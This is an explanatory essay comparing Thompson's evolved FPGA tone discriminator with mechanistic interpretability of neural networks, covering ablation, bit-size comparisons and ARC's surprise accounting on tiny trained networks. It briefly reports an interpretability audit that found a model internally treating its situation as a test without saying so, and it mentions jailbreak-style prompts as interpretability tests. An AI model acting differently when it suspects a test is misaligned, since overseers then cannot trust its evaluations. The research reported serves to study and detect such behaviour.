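# Does a system become harder to understand as it grows? Evolved circuits and neural networks compared

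## What is being compared, and what counts as understanding

Engineers design most machines part by part, so they can usually say what each part is for. Other machines come from an automated search. A computer program measures how well a candidate performs some task, changes it, and repeats this many thousands of times, building on the changes that help. The finished system may perform its task very well even though nobody knows how it does so, including the people who ran the search. Evolved circuits are electronic circuits that come from a search by repeated random variation and selection. Neural networks, the mathematical systems behind today's language models, come from a different search called training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks, which means working out the procedure a finished network carries out.

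*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an evolved circuit of at most a hundred cells that tells two audio tones apart. Later analysis explained much of the circuit but did not identify the physical effect it uses to measure time. Since then, researchers have worked out particular mechanisms inside language models with billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This is odd, because one would expect larger systems to be harder to understand. To see why it might be so, one needs to know what the two kinds of system consist of and whether "explained" means the same thing for both.

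### How an evolved circuit comes about

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose internal connections a user can change after manufacture by loading new data. The one Thompson used has a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each linked to its four neighbours. Each cell contains a function unit that computes a simple logical function of its inputs (for example, output 1 only if both inputs are 1). Electronic switches determine which neighbours supply those inputs and what the cell sends out on each side. A cell can also pass a signal from one neighbour to another while computing something else. The chip stores the switch settings in memory, so writing new bits to that memory changes the circuit. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to configure.

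An evolutionary algorithm searches among such strings. Thompson's started with fifty random strings. For each one, a desktop computer configured the chip, played test tones into it and scored the output. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to offspring of parents that the program chose at random, favouring higher scorers so that the top string had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. The program spliced two parents together at a random point with a probability of 0.7, and then flipped an average of 2.7 randomly chosen bits per string. It repeated this cycle for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

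The circuits were scored on the chip itself, not in simulation, so any physical property of the silicon that raised the score could survive selection, whether or not an engineer would have recognised it as logic. The score depended only on the output, so nothing in the process favoured an arrangement in which each cell has a separate function.

### What a neural network consists of

A neural network is a calculation built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 computes 6 − 4 and outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. A neuron's output is called its activation. Weights make up most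 of a network's parameters and stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. Neurons that compute in parallel form a layer, and each layer's activations feed into later layers.

Training starts from random parameters. The program runs the network on examples, measures the error, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce it, and shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions. This process is more directed than random mutation, but as in the evolutionary algorithm, performance drives the changes and no one assigns a role to any particular neuron.

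Most language models are transformers, a type of network that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in a form convenient for reverse engineering. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. That list is the start of what the paper calls the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its own result. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's position to another's. In "the keys to the cabinet", a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the place where the model has to predict "are". One part of a head's weights determines which tokens it draws on, and a separate part determines what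 it copies from them. An MLP layer works on each position separately, and its hidden units are what people call a transformer's neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every possible next token. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, counting each attention layer and the MLP layer that follows it as one.

In neural network research, a circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour. We call it a network circuit here to distinguish it from a hardware circuit. It consists of units, such as attention heads and neurons, and the connections between them.

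### Ablation

An obvious way to find out what a part does is to disable it and see what changes. Interpretability researchers call this ablation. For example, they set a neuron's activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, run the network again and compare the outputs. In hardware, the same operation is called clamping. Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, held its function output at a constant 0 or 1, and measured the score again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell. This gradually built up the largest set of cells that the evolved circuit could do without.

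Disabling parts to see which ones matter can give misleading results. Some cells in one corner of Thompson's array each lowered the score by too little for the program to detect when clamped, but the loss was clear once the program had clamped them all. Thompson had to check those cells by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Redundancy can mislead in a similar way. If either of two parts is enough for a job, removing one changes nothing, but removing both abolishes the behaviour. Even when removing a part changes the behaviour, the result does not show what the part contributes. Removing a radio's fuse silences the radio, for example, but only because it cuts off the power.

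### Local explanations and complete accounts

A local explanation describes how a system produces one behaviour on a limited set of inputs, while a complete account explains everything the system does, down to its parts. The two can differ greatly even for a simple device.

Suppose a box has twenty switches and one lamp. When switch 1 is off, the lamp copies switch 2. When switch 1 is on, the lamp follows a table with an entry for each of the 2¹⁹ (524,288) arrangements of the other nineteen switches, and a coin toss decided each entry. For half of all possible settings, "the lamp copies switch 2" is a short and exactly correct explanation. Ablation also supports it, because with switch 1 off, fixing any of switches 3 to 20 makes no difference. For the other half, anyone can open the box and read the table, but there is almost certainly no pattern in it that would allow a much shorter description.

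The record is available for real systems, as it is for the box. Thompson had all 1,800 configuration bits, and a company that trains a language model has every weight. Researchers want something more useful than the record, and they choose how much of the system it must cover.

The choice of inputs matters as much. A researcher who tested the box only with switch 1 off would report complete success. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) raises this worry about language models and argues that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts what happens in new situations. The post proposes testing explanations on gibberish, on patterns new to the model that are introduced in the prompt, and on prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

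Some useful explanations are very local. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to turn a set of activations into a passage of text, and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the text. When they audited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the passages revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without this appearing in its output. Such a passage describes what the activations represent at one point, for one input, but doesn't explain how the weights produced those activations.

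The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, sets a much stricter standard with *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks. ARC wants to deduce an estimate of a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on sample inputs, and it measures in bits how much coincidence remains unexplained. By this standard, ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters but has failed to fully understand one with 432. It also thinks researchers who hope to explain networks completely have put too little effort into slightly complex models and too much into partial explanations of enormous ones.

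Complete accounts have been a serious goal even for enormous systems. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), they were for a long time the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, although the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within eighteen months.

The puzzle therefore compares the lack of a complete explanation for one system with partial explanations of another. Thompson's evolved circuit has no complete account, though parts of it are well explained. Researchers have also worked out particular mechanisms in large language models, but nobody has a complete account of such a model. This removes some of the paradox, but it does not explain why a circuit of a hundred cells was so hard to understand.

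### Four candidate causes of difficulty

The number of parts can affect how hard a system is to understand only in combination with how varied the parts are and how they interact. A wall of a million identical bricks, for example, is easy to understand. But more parts do mean more to describe, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500.

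Entanglement is the degree to which a system's parts lack separate jobs, so that explaining one requires explaining many others. Human designers avoid it. According to Thompson, they break a system into parts they can understand individually, restrict how those parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. The evolutionary algorithm was not restricted in this way, and the evolved circuit is full of feedback paths. Neural networks pose a similar problem. Reverse engineering a network requires dividing it into parts that can be studied in relative isolation, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it is not obvious how to do this. Even neurons, which look like the natural choice, are problematic because some respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons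 by storing them as overlapping directions.

The residual stream gives another reason to expect entanglement. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already added their outputs to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

A third possibility is that difficulty depends on the task. A model that can answer questions about chemistry, French grammar and football must store many facts and regularities, and a complete account of the model has to include them all, just as one of the box has to include its table. Telling two tones apart appears to require far less. But even a task that is easy to state may have a solution that is hard to understand. ARC's 432-parameter network, for example, only has to find the position of the second-largest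 number in a sequence of ten.

Finally, the two systems differ in their physical medium. A neural network is arithmetic, so a researcher can copy it, halt it at any step, read every activation without disturbing the rest, and run the same input again. An evolved circuit is a physical object in which voltages vary continuously, and attaching a probe can alter the signal it is meant to measure. The wiring diagram may also omit some influences. Some of the cells in Thompson's circuit affected the output although no wired path led from them to it.

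A small evolved circuit and a large language model differ in all four respects, so comparing only these two cannot show which difference matters. Small trained networks help separate the differences. They have few parts, a simple task and no physical medium to account for, but like the evolved circuit, they come from a search that no one directed part by part.

### Sizes in bits

Cells and parameters are different kinds of thing, so comparing their numbers means little. Bits are a common unit, where a bit is a single choice between two options. Thompson's configuration has 18 bits for each cell. A neural network's size in bits is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one, commonly 32 for small networks and 16 for large ones.

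| System | Adjustable settings | Bits for each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ARC more or less fully understands | 32 parameters | 32 | 1,024 |
| Thompson's evolved circuit | 1,800 switch settings | 1 | 1,800 |
| Network that ARC does not fully understand | 432 parameters | 32 | 13,824 |
| Language model with one billion parameters | 1,000,000,000 parameters | 16 | 16,000,000,000 |

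On this scale, the evolved circuit is nearly twice the size of one of ARC's two networks and about an eighth the size of the other. The language model is almost nine million times the size of the evolved circuit, though a billion parameters is small for a language model.

These totals measure storage, which can exceed what the search determined. ARC treats the number of bits in a network's weights as only an upper limit on the amount of selection that went into it. A ten-parameter network occupies 320 bits at this precision, but ARC's explanation accounts for only about 40. Similarly, Thompson traced every path leading to the evolved circuit's output and found that only about half of the cells and wires lay on one.

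In other ways the totals are too low. ARC's 432-parameter network reuses many of its weights at each of the ten steps in its sequence, and a transformer reuses its weights at every token, so a few parameters can specify a long computation. For the evolved circuit, the 1,800 bits record the switch settings but not the physical properties of the silicon, such as how long a signal takes to cross a particular cell. When Thompson loaded the best string into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. By contrast, a neural network's parameters and the arrangement of its layers determine its output, apart from rounding.

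A total in bits also doesn't reflect how the cells are arranged. One could configure the same hundred cells as separate devices, each with its own input and output, and explain them one at a time. That configuration would also take 1,800 bits.

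## The evolved tone discriminator: what was explained and what was not

The circuit in Thompson's experiment had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both tones were square waves, which switch between a high and a low voltage. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other.

Thompson did not allow the circuit a clock or a resistor and capacitor outside the chip, either of which would have made the task easy. With a clock, a signal that ticks at a fixed rate, a designer could count the ticks in each cycle of the tone. A resistor and capacitor could also measure time, because a capacitor charges through a resistor at a predictable speed. The chip's cells respond in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), whereas one cycle lasts 0.1 milliseconds at 10 kHz and 1 millisecond at 1 kHz. The array therefore had to distinguish between intervals at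 least 20,000 times as long as the response time of its cells, which many people thought would be impossible.

### How the behaviour evolved

To score a configuration, Thompson's equipment played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and took a reading of the average output voltage during each burst. The score was proportional to

|k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

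The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%. Thompson chose them so that a configuration that copied its input to its output would score zero. With equal constants, slight frequency-dependent errors in the readings gave these useless configurations a positive score, and the search never got past them. The vertical bars discard the sign, so it did not matter which tone produced the high output.

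Averaging the voltage also rewarded partial success. In earlier attempts, the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and the search failed.

None of the fifty random starting configurations could do the task. The best of them output a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220 the best configuration was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,100 its output was almost perfectly steady for the 1 kHz tone but still followed the input at 10 kHz. This neat behaviour then disappeared, and by generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very irregular waveforms. Sometime before generation 2,800 the polarity reversed, so that the 10 kHz tone now produced the high output. The last errors were occasional spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100.

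The irregular waveforms show that the cells were not working as logic gates in the usual sense. A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors, and its output normally moves quickly to one extreme or the other. Designers follow rules that let them ignore the values in between, but the evolutionary algorithm did not enforce those rules.

The final evolved circuit also responds sensibly to tones that were not used in its evolution. Its output is steadily high above 4.5 kHz and steadily low below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, the output flickers between low and high, and is high more of the time as the frequency rises.

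### The cells that matter

Thompson's clamping search left 32 cells that the evolved circuit needed. Some had no wired path to the output, and Thompson shaded these grey in the diagram. Clamping one grey cell in the top left corner had only a small effect, adding unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delaying its response to a change of tone. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit's behaviour, even though no other cell used the result of that cell's function. Thompson suggested that the grey cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

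Layzell (1998), a colleague of Thompson's at the University of Sussex, wrote in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that nobody yet knew precisely how the discriminator worked. Layzell explained that this was hard to find out because test equipment cannot reach the individual elements inside an FPGA, and a simulation cannot practically include every physical property of silicon that an evolved circuit might exploit.

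Thompson and Layzell then analysed the evolved circuit and reported their results in 1999. The work took months, according to Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*.

They first noticed that the output was always either high or low, even at intermediate frequencies. This suggested that digital logic might describe at least part of the evolved circuit. They provisionally treated every cell as a perfect logic gate, redrew the configuration as a logic diagram, and divided the diagram into three parts, A, B and C.

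The diagram contains several feedback loops, in which a gate's output passes through other gates and returns to its own input. Digital designers normally use a clock to let signals complete such a loop only at set moments, so that every gate can settle before its inputs change again. This circuit had no clock, so the logic diagram was not guaranteed to predict its behaviour correctly.

However, in many of the gates in parts A and B, one input can make the others irrelevant. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0, whatever the other is. If a loop runs through that other input, the returning signal then has no effect, and the loop is broken. When the evolved circuit's input goes high, every loop in A and B is broken this way. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in A and B reach fixed values, which they keep until the input goes low again.

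Part C is built around a multiplexer, a component that passes on only one of its inputs at a time. While part B is static, the multiplexer passes on its own earlier output, which returns to it after about 9 nanoseconds. This loop inverts the signal an even number of times, so the signal comes back unchanged and the loop can hold a steady value. The output of the whole circuit comes from this loop.

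### A memory with no visible activity

Part C was now the only part that could still be active while the input was high, so Thompson and Layzell watched the output closely and found that it changes only when the input falls. They also found that the evolved circuit doesn't need a continuous tone, because it responds correctly to a single high pulse. A short pulse makes the output go high and a long one makes it go low, within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The length of the low intervals between pulses makes no difference as long as they last at least 200 nanoseconds.

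The evolved circuit therefore measures how long the input stays high, which is 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) for the 10 kHz tone and 500 for the 1 kHz tone. This is hard to explain from the logic diagram. In both cases parts A and B settle within the first 20 nanoseconds, and part C is static too. The short pulse ends after 50 microseconds and the long one continues for another 450 without any gate changing, yet the output afterwards is different. Something on the chip must have changed during those 450 microseconds without showing up as activity in any gate.

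Thompson and Layzell checked this in several ways. Power consumption, which in this kind of chip depends on how quickly the internal voltages change, fell to its idle level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. This sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour they were trying to observe, but they saw at least one signal from every loop while the discriminator was still working, and none showed any activity during the pulse. Extremely short pulses, called glitches, could have been circulating too quickly to be visible at the pin, so they configured two cells as a detector that a glitch would trigger. It detected none in any of the loops.

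They then simulated the evolved circuit in PSpice, a program for modelling electronics, and tried many different values for the delays and stray electrical effects. The simulated version settled as quickly as the real one but never told the tones apart. They also built a version from separate multiplexer chips, imitating the way the FPGA constructs its gates and matching the relative delays, but this failed too. Both copies had the same logic and feedback loops as the original, which suggests that the original depends on something the circuit diagram does not show.

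Thompson and Layzell also examined the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all, because a mechanism may be easier to recognise before later generations have refined it. After a pulse, this circuit's output oscillates at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse was. The output of its immediate predecessor always oscillates at the lower frequency. The two circuits have exactly the same logic diagram. The mutations that separate them changed such things as the source of an input that a cell's function does not use. These changes would have had no effect in a system of ideal gates, but on the real chip they produced the first ability to discriminate.

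### What the analysis explained

Part A of the final evolved circuit oscillates in a similar way. When the input falls, the loops in part A restart, and their behaviour during the first 100 nanoseconds depends on how long the pulse was. Parts B and C turn this brief difference in behaviour into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this process in detail and simulated it successfully.

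The process depends on exactly how long signals take to travel from A to B and C. The grey cells all lie next to the paths of these signals or form part of them. When Thompson and Layzell varied the corresponding delays in the simulation, the results were similar to those of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells therefore fine-tune the timing, but Thompson and Layzell did not establish whether this happens through the power supply, electromagnetic coupling or some other route.

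Thompson and Layzell did not explain how the length of the pulse affects the state from which part A starts. They guessed that a parasitic capacitance, an unintended ability of some structure on the chip to store charge, slowly charges or discharges while the input is high, but they could not confirm this. They ruled out most of the alternatives, including circulating signals, the chip heating itself, and metastability, a condition in which a logic element hovers between 0 and 1 before settling.

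So they could explain how the evolved circuit uses the information about pulse length, but not how the chip stores it. The circuit needs this stored information to do its task, so the gap is serious, but it is much narrower than popular versions of the story suggest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, says that the evolved circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. In Thompson's measurements, it worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C. When a light bulb heated the chip to 43 °C, about 12 °C above its usual temperature, the output for the 10 kHz tone was still high almost all the time.

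The circuit's dependence on one particular piece of silicon is real but easy to exaggerate. The best configuration did somewhat worse in another region of the chip, but another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations in that region, the search had recovered perfect performance.

Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* raises a more practical concern: people may be unable to fully verify a design that they cannot fully understand or re-create. Thompson and Layzell's results partly answer this. Each test during evolution lasted only five seconds, which is too short to detect a fault that appears suddenly after a long period of normal behaviour, as can happen even in simple systems with feedback. But the input forces the logic back into a stable state every time it goes high, so erratic behaviour is very unlikely to build up. Thompson and Layzell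 could establish this without knowing how the chip stores the pulse length. Their argument does not cover changes in the chip itself, such as ageing, which could affect the unidentified mechanism.

### Number of parts, feedback or physics?

The gap in the explanation could come from the number of cells, the feedback loops or the physics that the logic diagram omits. Other evolved designs help distinguish these possibilities.

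In *The Genetic Algorithm as a Discovery Engine*, Miller, Kalganova and colleagues evolved designs for circuits that add and multiply binary numbers. They worked in simulation with ideal gates, whose outputs depend only on the logical values of their inputs. Signals could travel in only one direction, so there were no feedback loops.

Their smallest multipliers take two numbers from 0 to 3. Each number has two binary digits, A₂A₁ and B₂B₁, and the product has up to four. A conventional design works like long multiplication: it multiplies individual digits, then adds the results and carries where necessary. One of the evolved designs obtains the third digit of the product, counting from the right, without carrying anything:

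P₃ = (A₂ AND B₂) AND NOT (A₁ AND B₁)

In other words, the third digit is 1 if both numbers are at least 2 and they are not both odd. This is correct, because 2 × 2 is 100 in binary and 2 × 3 is 110, but 3 × 3 is 1001. The method looks strange at first, but Boolean algebra, the algebra of logical operations, can prove it equivalent to the conventional one. The whole design uses seven gates, as few as the best conventional design.

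Miller and colleagues also found a general principle by comparing evolved adders of different sizes. The two-bit adder consisted of two one-bit adders, with the first passing its carry to the second. Engineers already knew this arrangement, called ripple carry, which works for numbers of any length.

Larger multipliers were harder to interpret. The best evolved design for multiplying two three-bit numbers used 26 gates, compared with 30 in the conventional design, but the researchers could not see any repeating modules in it. Some digits of the product depended on others in ways that have no counterpart in the conventional design. *Principles in the Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits-Part I* (Miller, Job and Vassilev, 2000) continued the search for general principles. *Case-Based Reasoning and Evolutionary Computation Techniques for FPGA programming* (Job, 2001) found reusable modules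 by examining large collections of evolved designs together.

The largest of these multipliers have more parts than Thompson's discriminator, which has 32 functional cells. Vassilev, Job and Miller (2000), in *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits*, evolved a four-bit multiplier with 57 gates. Perhaps nobody has a short explanation of why those gates multiply correctly, but the list of gates and connections determines the output for each of the 256 possible pairs of numbers, so the output cannot depend on an unidentified physical effect. The number of parts alone therefore cannot explain why the account of the discriminator is incomplete.

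The multipliers have no feedback, so they cannot show whether feedback was responsible. A better test is an oscillator that Thompson had evolved earlier in a simulation of 100 logic gates. According to Layzell, each gate had a delay of about 1 nanosecond, but the output repeated only every 0.25 milliseconds. The oscillator used feedback loops to bridge this difference in timescale, which was similar to the one in the tone task. Gordon and Bentley report that an algorithm for dividing networks into groups found no significant modules in the oscillator.

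Even so, its timing has a simple explanation. The oscillator combines two fast oscillations with almost the same frequency, which drift in and out of step. If one ran at 100 MHz and the other at 100.004 MHz, for example, they would come into step 4,000 times a second, producing a slow 4 kHz rhythm. Analysts found this despite the oscillator's feedback and lack of modules. Because it existed in simulation, they could inspect any signal without disturbing it.

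The closest comparison is a later experiment in which Thompson and Layzell evolved another discriminator for the same two tones. They again used a 10 by 10 array and allowed feedback, but they also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuit could use or ignore. To get a more robust result, they tested each candidate under varied conditions. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of student slides (Silva and Floriano, 2009), reports that each candidate ran on four chips at once and only the lowest of the four scores counted. A configuration that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would therefore have scored badly.

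The resulting circuit used the clock, and when Thompson and Layzell simulated it in PSpice, the simulation behaved exactly like the hardware. Silva and Floriano nevertheless say that nobody can explain exactly why it works. A successful simulation shows that the model includes everything the behaviour depends on, even though it doesn't explain that behaviour. No model of the original discriminator is complete in this way.

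| Evolved system | Parts | Feedback allowed? | Does a logic simulation reproduce its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tone discriminator | 32 functional cells | Yes | No |
| Tone discriminator with a clock | Up to 100 cells | Yes | Yes |
| Slow oscillator | Up to 100 gates | Yes | Yes (it evolved in simulation) |
| Four-bit multiplier | 57 gates | No | Yes (its gates are ideal) |

These comparisons point to physics that the model omits. The experiment with the clock is particularly informative because it kept the task and the size of the array the same, but it changed two things at once. The clock provided another way to measure time, and the varied conditions penalised circuits that relied on the properties of a particular chip. We cannot tell which mattered more, but both made the evolved circuit less likely to depend on an obscure physical effect.

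Feedback still helped make the circuit hard to understand. Every chip has stray capacitance, but in conventional designs, digital design rules keep it from affecting the result. In the original discriminator, a small physical effect, whatever it is, supplies the memory, and the feedback loops amplify it into a difference large enough to determine the output.

A behaviour that depends on physics outside the wiring diagram can also be easy to explain once someone finds the influence responsible. In another experiment, Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator and got a radio instead. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) recounts that the circuit picked up the signal radiated by a nearby computer and passed it to the output. Analysing the circuit's own components alone could not have explained the oscillation, but the explanation fits in one sentence. The tone discriminator may have an equally short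 explanation, such as a particular capacitance, which remains unknown because nobody could measure it inside the chip. This obstacle does not arise for a neural network, because its weights fully specify its computation.

In some physical systems, it is unclear what to count as a part. *Evolution in Materio* describes a discriminator for 100 Hz and 5 kHz tones that researchers evolved in a physical material instead of an array of logic cells. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working device. The number of components would be a very poor measure of how difficult such a device is to understand.

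### Attempts to repeat the work

Thompson's experiment was difficult to repeat for years because Xilinx had discontinued the chip. Its successors were unsuitable because manufacturers no longer published how the configuration bits corresponded to the hardware. This changed in 2015, when programmers published the format they had worked out for another FPGA, the Lattice iCE40.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used this chip to evolve hardware without a clock. They first measured how much chips of the same model differ by loading a simple hand-designed oscillator into four of them. In this oscillator, a signal travels through a sequence of cells. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across the four chips, a difference of almost 6%. An evolved circuit can exploit such differences, but they do not appear in its configuration.

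They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. Even under normal conditions, the oscillator was less stable than Thompson's discriminator, since its frequency could be off by up to 100 Hz. The results confirm that circuits evolved on modern hardware can still depend strongly on a particular chip and its temperature.

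Whitley and colleagues were still trying to evolve a tone discriminator when they published these results. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, published the following year, reports that another group succeeded on the same family of chips.

The 2022 paper describes a method that allows over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as previous approaches, making it practical to evolve and compare many more discriminators. But a discriminator on a Lattice chip may measure time quite differently from Thompson's, so explaining one would not necessarily reveal how the original chip stored the length of a pulse.

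## Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Unmeasured physics left a gap in the explanation of the tone discriminator. If a very small neural network is hard to explain, unmeasured physics cannot be the reason. The *AlgZoo* networks, which ARC published in January 2026, have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC trained them on four kinds of simple algorithmic task, and has spent by far the most time on the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

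### The task and the networks

The networks for this task are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. The neurons' activations, known collectively as the hidden state, carry information from one step to the next. For a network with d neurons and a sequence of n numbers x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, the calculation is:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + u xₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, n − 1

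scores = V hₙ

Here u contains one weight per neuron for the incoming number, W contains a weight for every connection from a neuron at one step to a neuron at the next, and V converts the final hidden state into one score for each position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. The network has d + d² + nd parameters.

| Neurons | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC consider it explained? |
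|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

The accuracies are for sequences of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. A programmer could solve the task in a few lines by keeping track of the two largest numbers so far and their positions. Finding out what a trained network does instead is harder.

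### Ten parameters

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC begins by rescaling the neurons so that their input weights are +1 and −1, which has no effect on the output. It then becomes easy to see how a perfect version of the network would work. ARC constructed one by hand, with these weights:

W = (−1, +1; +1, −1) and V = (+1, −1; −1, +1)

The semicolons separate the rows. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the activations after the first step are 3 and 0. At the second step, the first neuron computes −3 + 5 = 2, while the second computes 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU replaces with 0. The scores are therefore 2 and −2, and the network correctly chooses the first position. In general, the first neuron is active at the end if the second number is larger, and the second neuron is active if the first is larger.

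The trained network works the same way, but its weights are less exact. If x₀ is positive, then at the second step the first neuron computes x₁ − p x₀ and the second neuron computes q x₀ − x₁, where p is at most 1 and q is at least 1. For example, if p were 0.8, q were 1.2 and x₀ were 10, the first neuron would be active when x₁ was above 8 and the second when x₁ was below 12, so both would be active when x₁ was between 8 and 12.

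This gives three cases for positive x₀, and there are three similar ones for negative x₀. On a graph with x₀ on one axis and x₁ on the other, the six cases are wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge the network is linear, so the second score minus the first has the form

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with positive a₀ and a₁ that differ from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges only one neuron is active, and it is always the right one. Mistakes are possible only in the two wedges where both are active, which contain the line x₀ = x₁. If a₀ and a₁ were equal there, Δ would change sign exactly on that line and the network would never be wrong.

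In the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. Δ therefore changes sign along a slightly tilted line, and the network gives the wrong answer for inputs that fall between the two lines. Inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the fraction of a full circle between the lines. This is 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

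### Mechanistic estimates and surprise accounting

When an accuracy is deduced from the weights in this way rather than measured by sampling, ARC calls it a mechanistic estimate. A crude mechanistic estimate, made before looking at any weights, would be that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time.

ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The first compares their error with the error from sampling with the same amount of computation. The analysis of the ten-parameter network does very well by this measure, because it took only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match its precision. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a more extreme example, in which a rare output occurs only when three independent conditions all hold. Estimating its probability directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the three conditions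 can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples.

The other way is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces with an arrangement of logic gates. It has eight inputs, and its output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values. Without an explanation, each of these results is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

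A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate. This counts as 1 bit of surprise, since the gate could have been an AND gate. But an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each of the 256 results now contributes only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107 bits.

One half of the arrangement computes the logical opposite of the other half, so one of the two signals reaching the last gate is always TRUE. Confirming this explanation takes 23 checks, each with two possible results, and leaves nothing unexplained, so the total is 23 bits. A search for a better explanation would probably fail, because the arrangement was built by choosing one half at random and negating it to get the other.

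For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of all the weights and whether the absolute value of each of the four weights in W is above or below 1. It counts another 4 bits for comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four outer wedges. In each of the other two wedges, the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ is a coincidence of about 1 in 2¹¹, so the two together add 22 bits. Almost no surprise remains, so the total is about 40 bits.

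ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. A total surprise of forty bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to reach such high accuracy. If a network has memorised some facts, a table of those facts is good enough, however long it is, provided that no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

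This is much stricter than asking what the parts do. "One neuron responds when the second number is larger, and the other when the first is larger" correctly describes the ten-parameter network, but it would describe equally well a network with the same design and less precise weights that made a mistake on one in twenty sequences. To deduce the error rate, ARC also had to explain how precisely the weights fit together.

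### Why checking every case stops working

The analysis of the ten-parameter network was close to brute force, because it consisted of examining the linear regions one at a time. At every step, each ReLU neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero, and for any fixed pattern of these outcomes the whole network is linear. More neurons or steps allow more patterns, and therefore more regions. Two neurons over two steps allow at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns, of which only six occur. Four neurons over three steps allow at most 2¹² = 4,096, and sixteen neurons over ten steps allow at most 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸.

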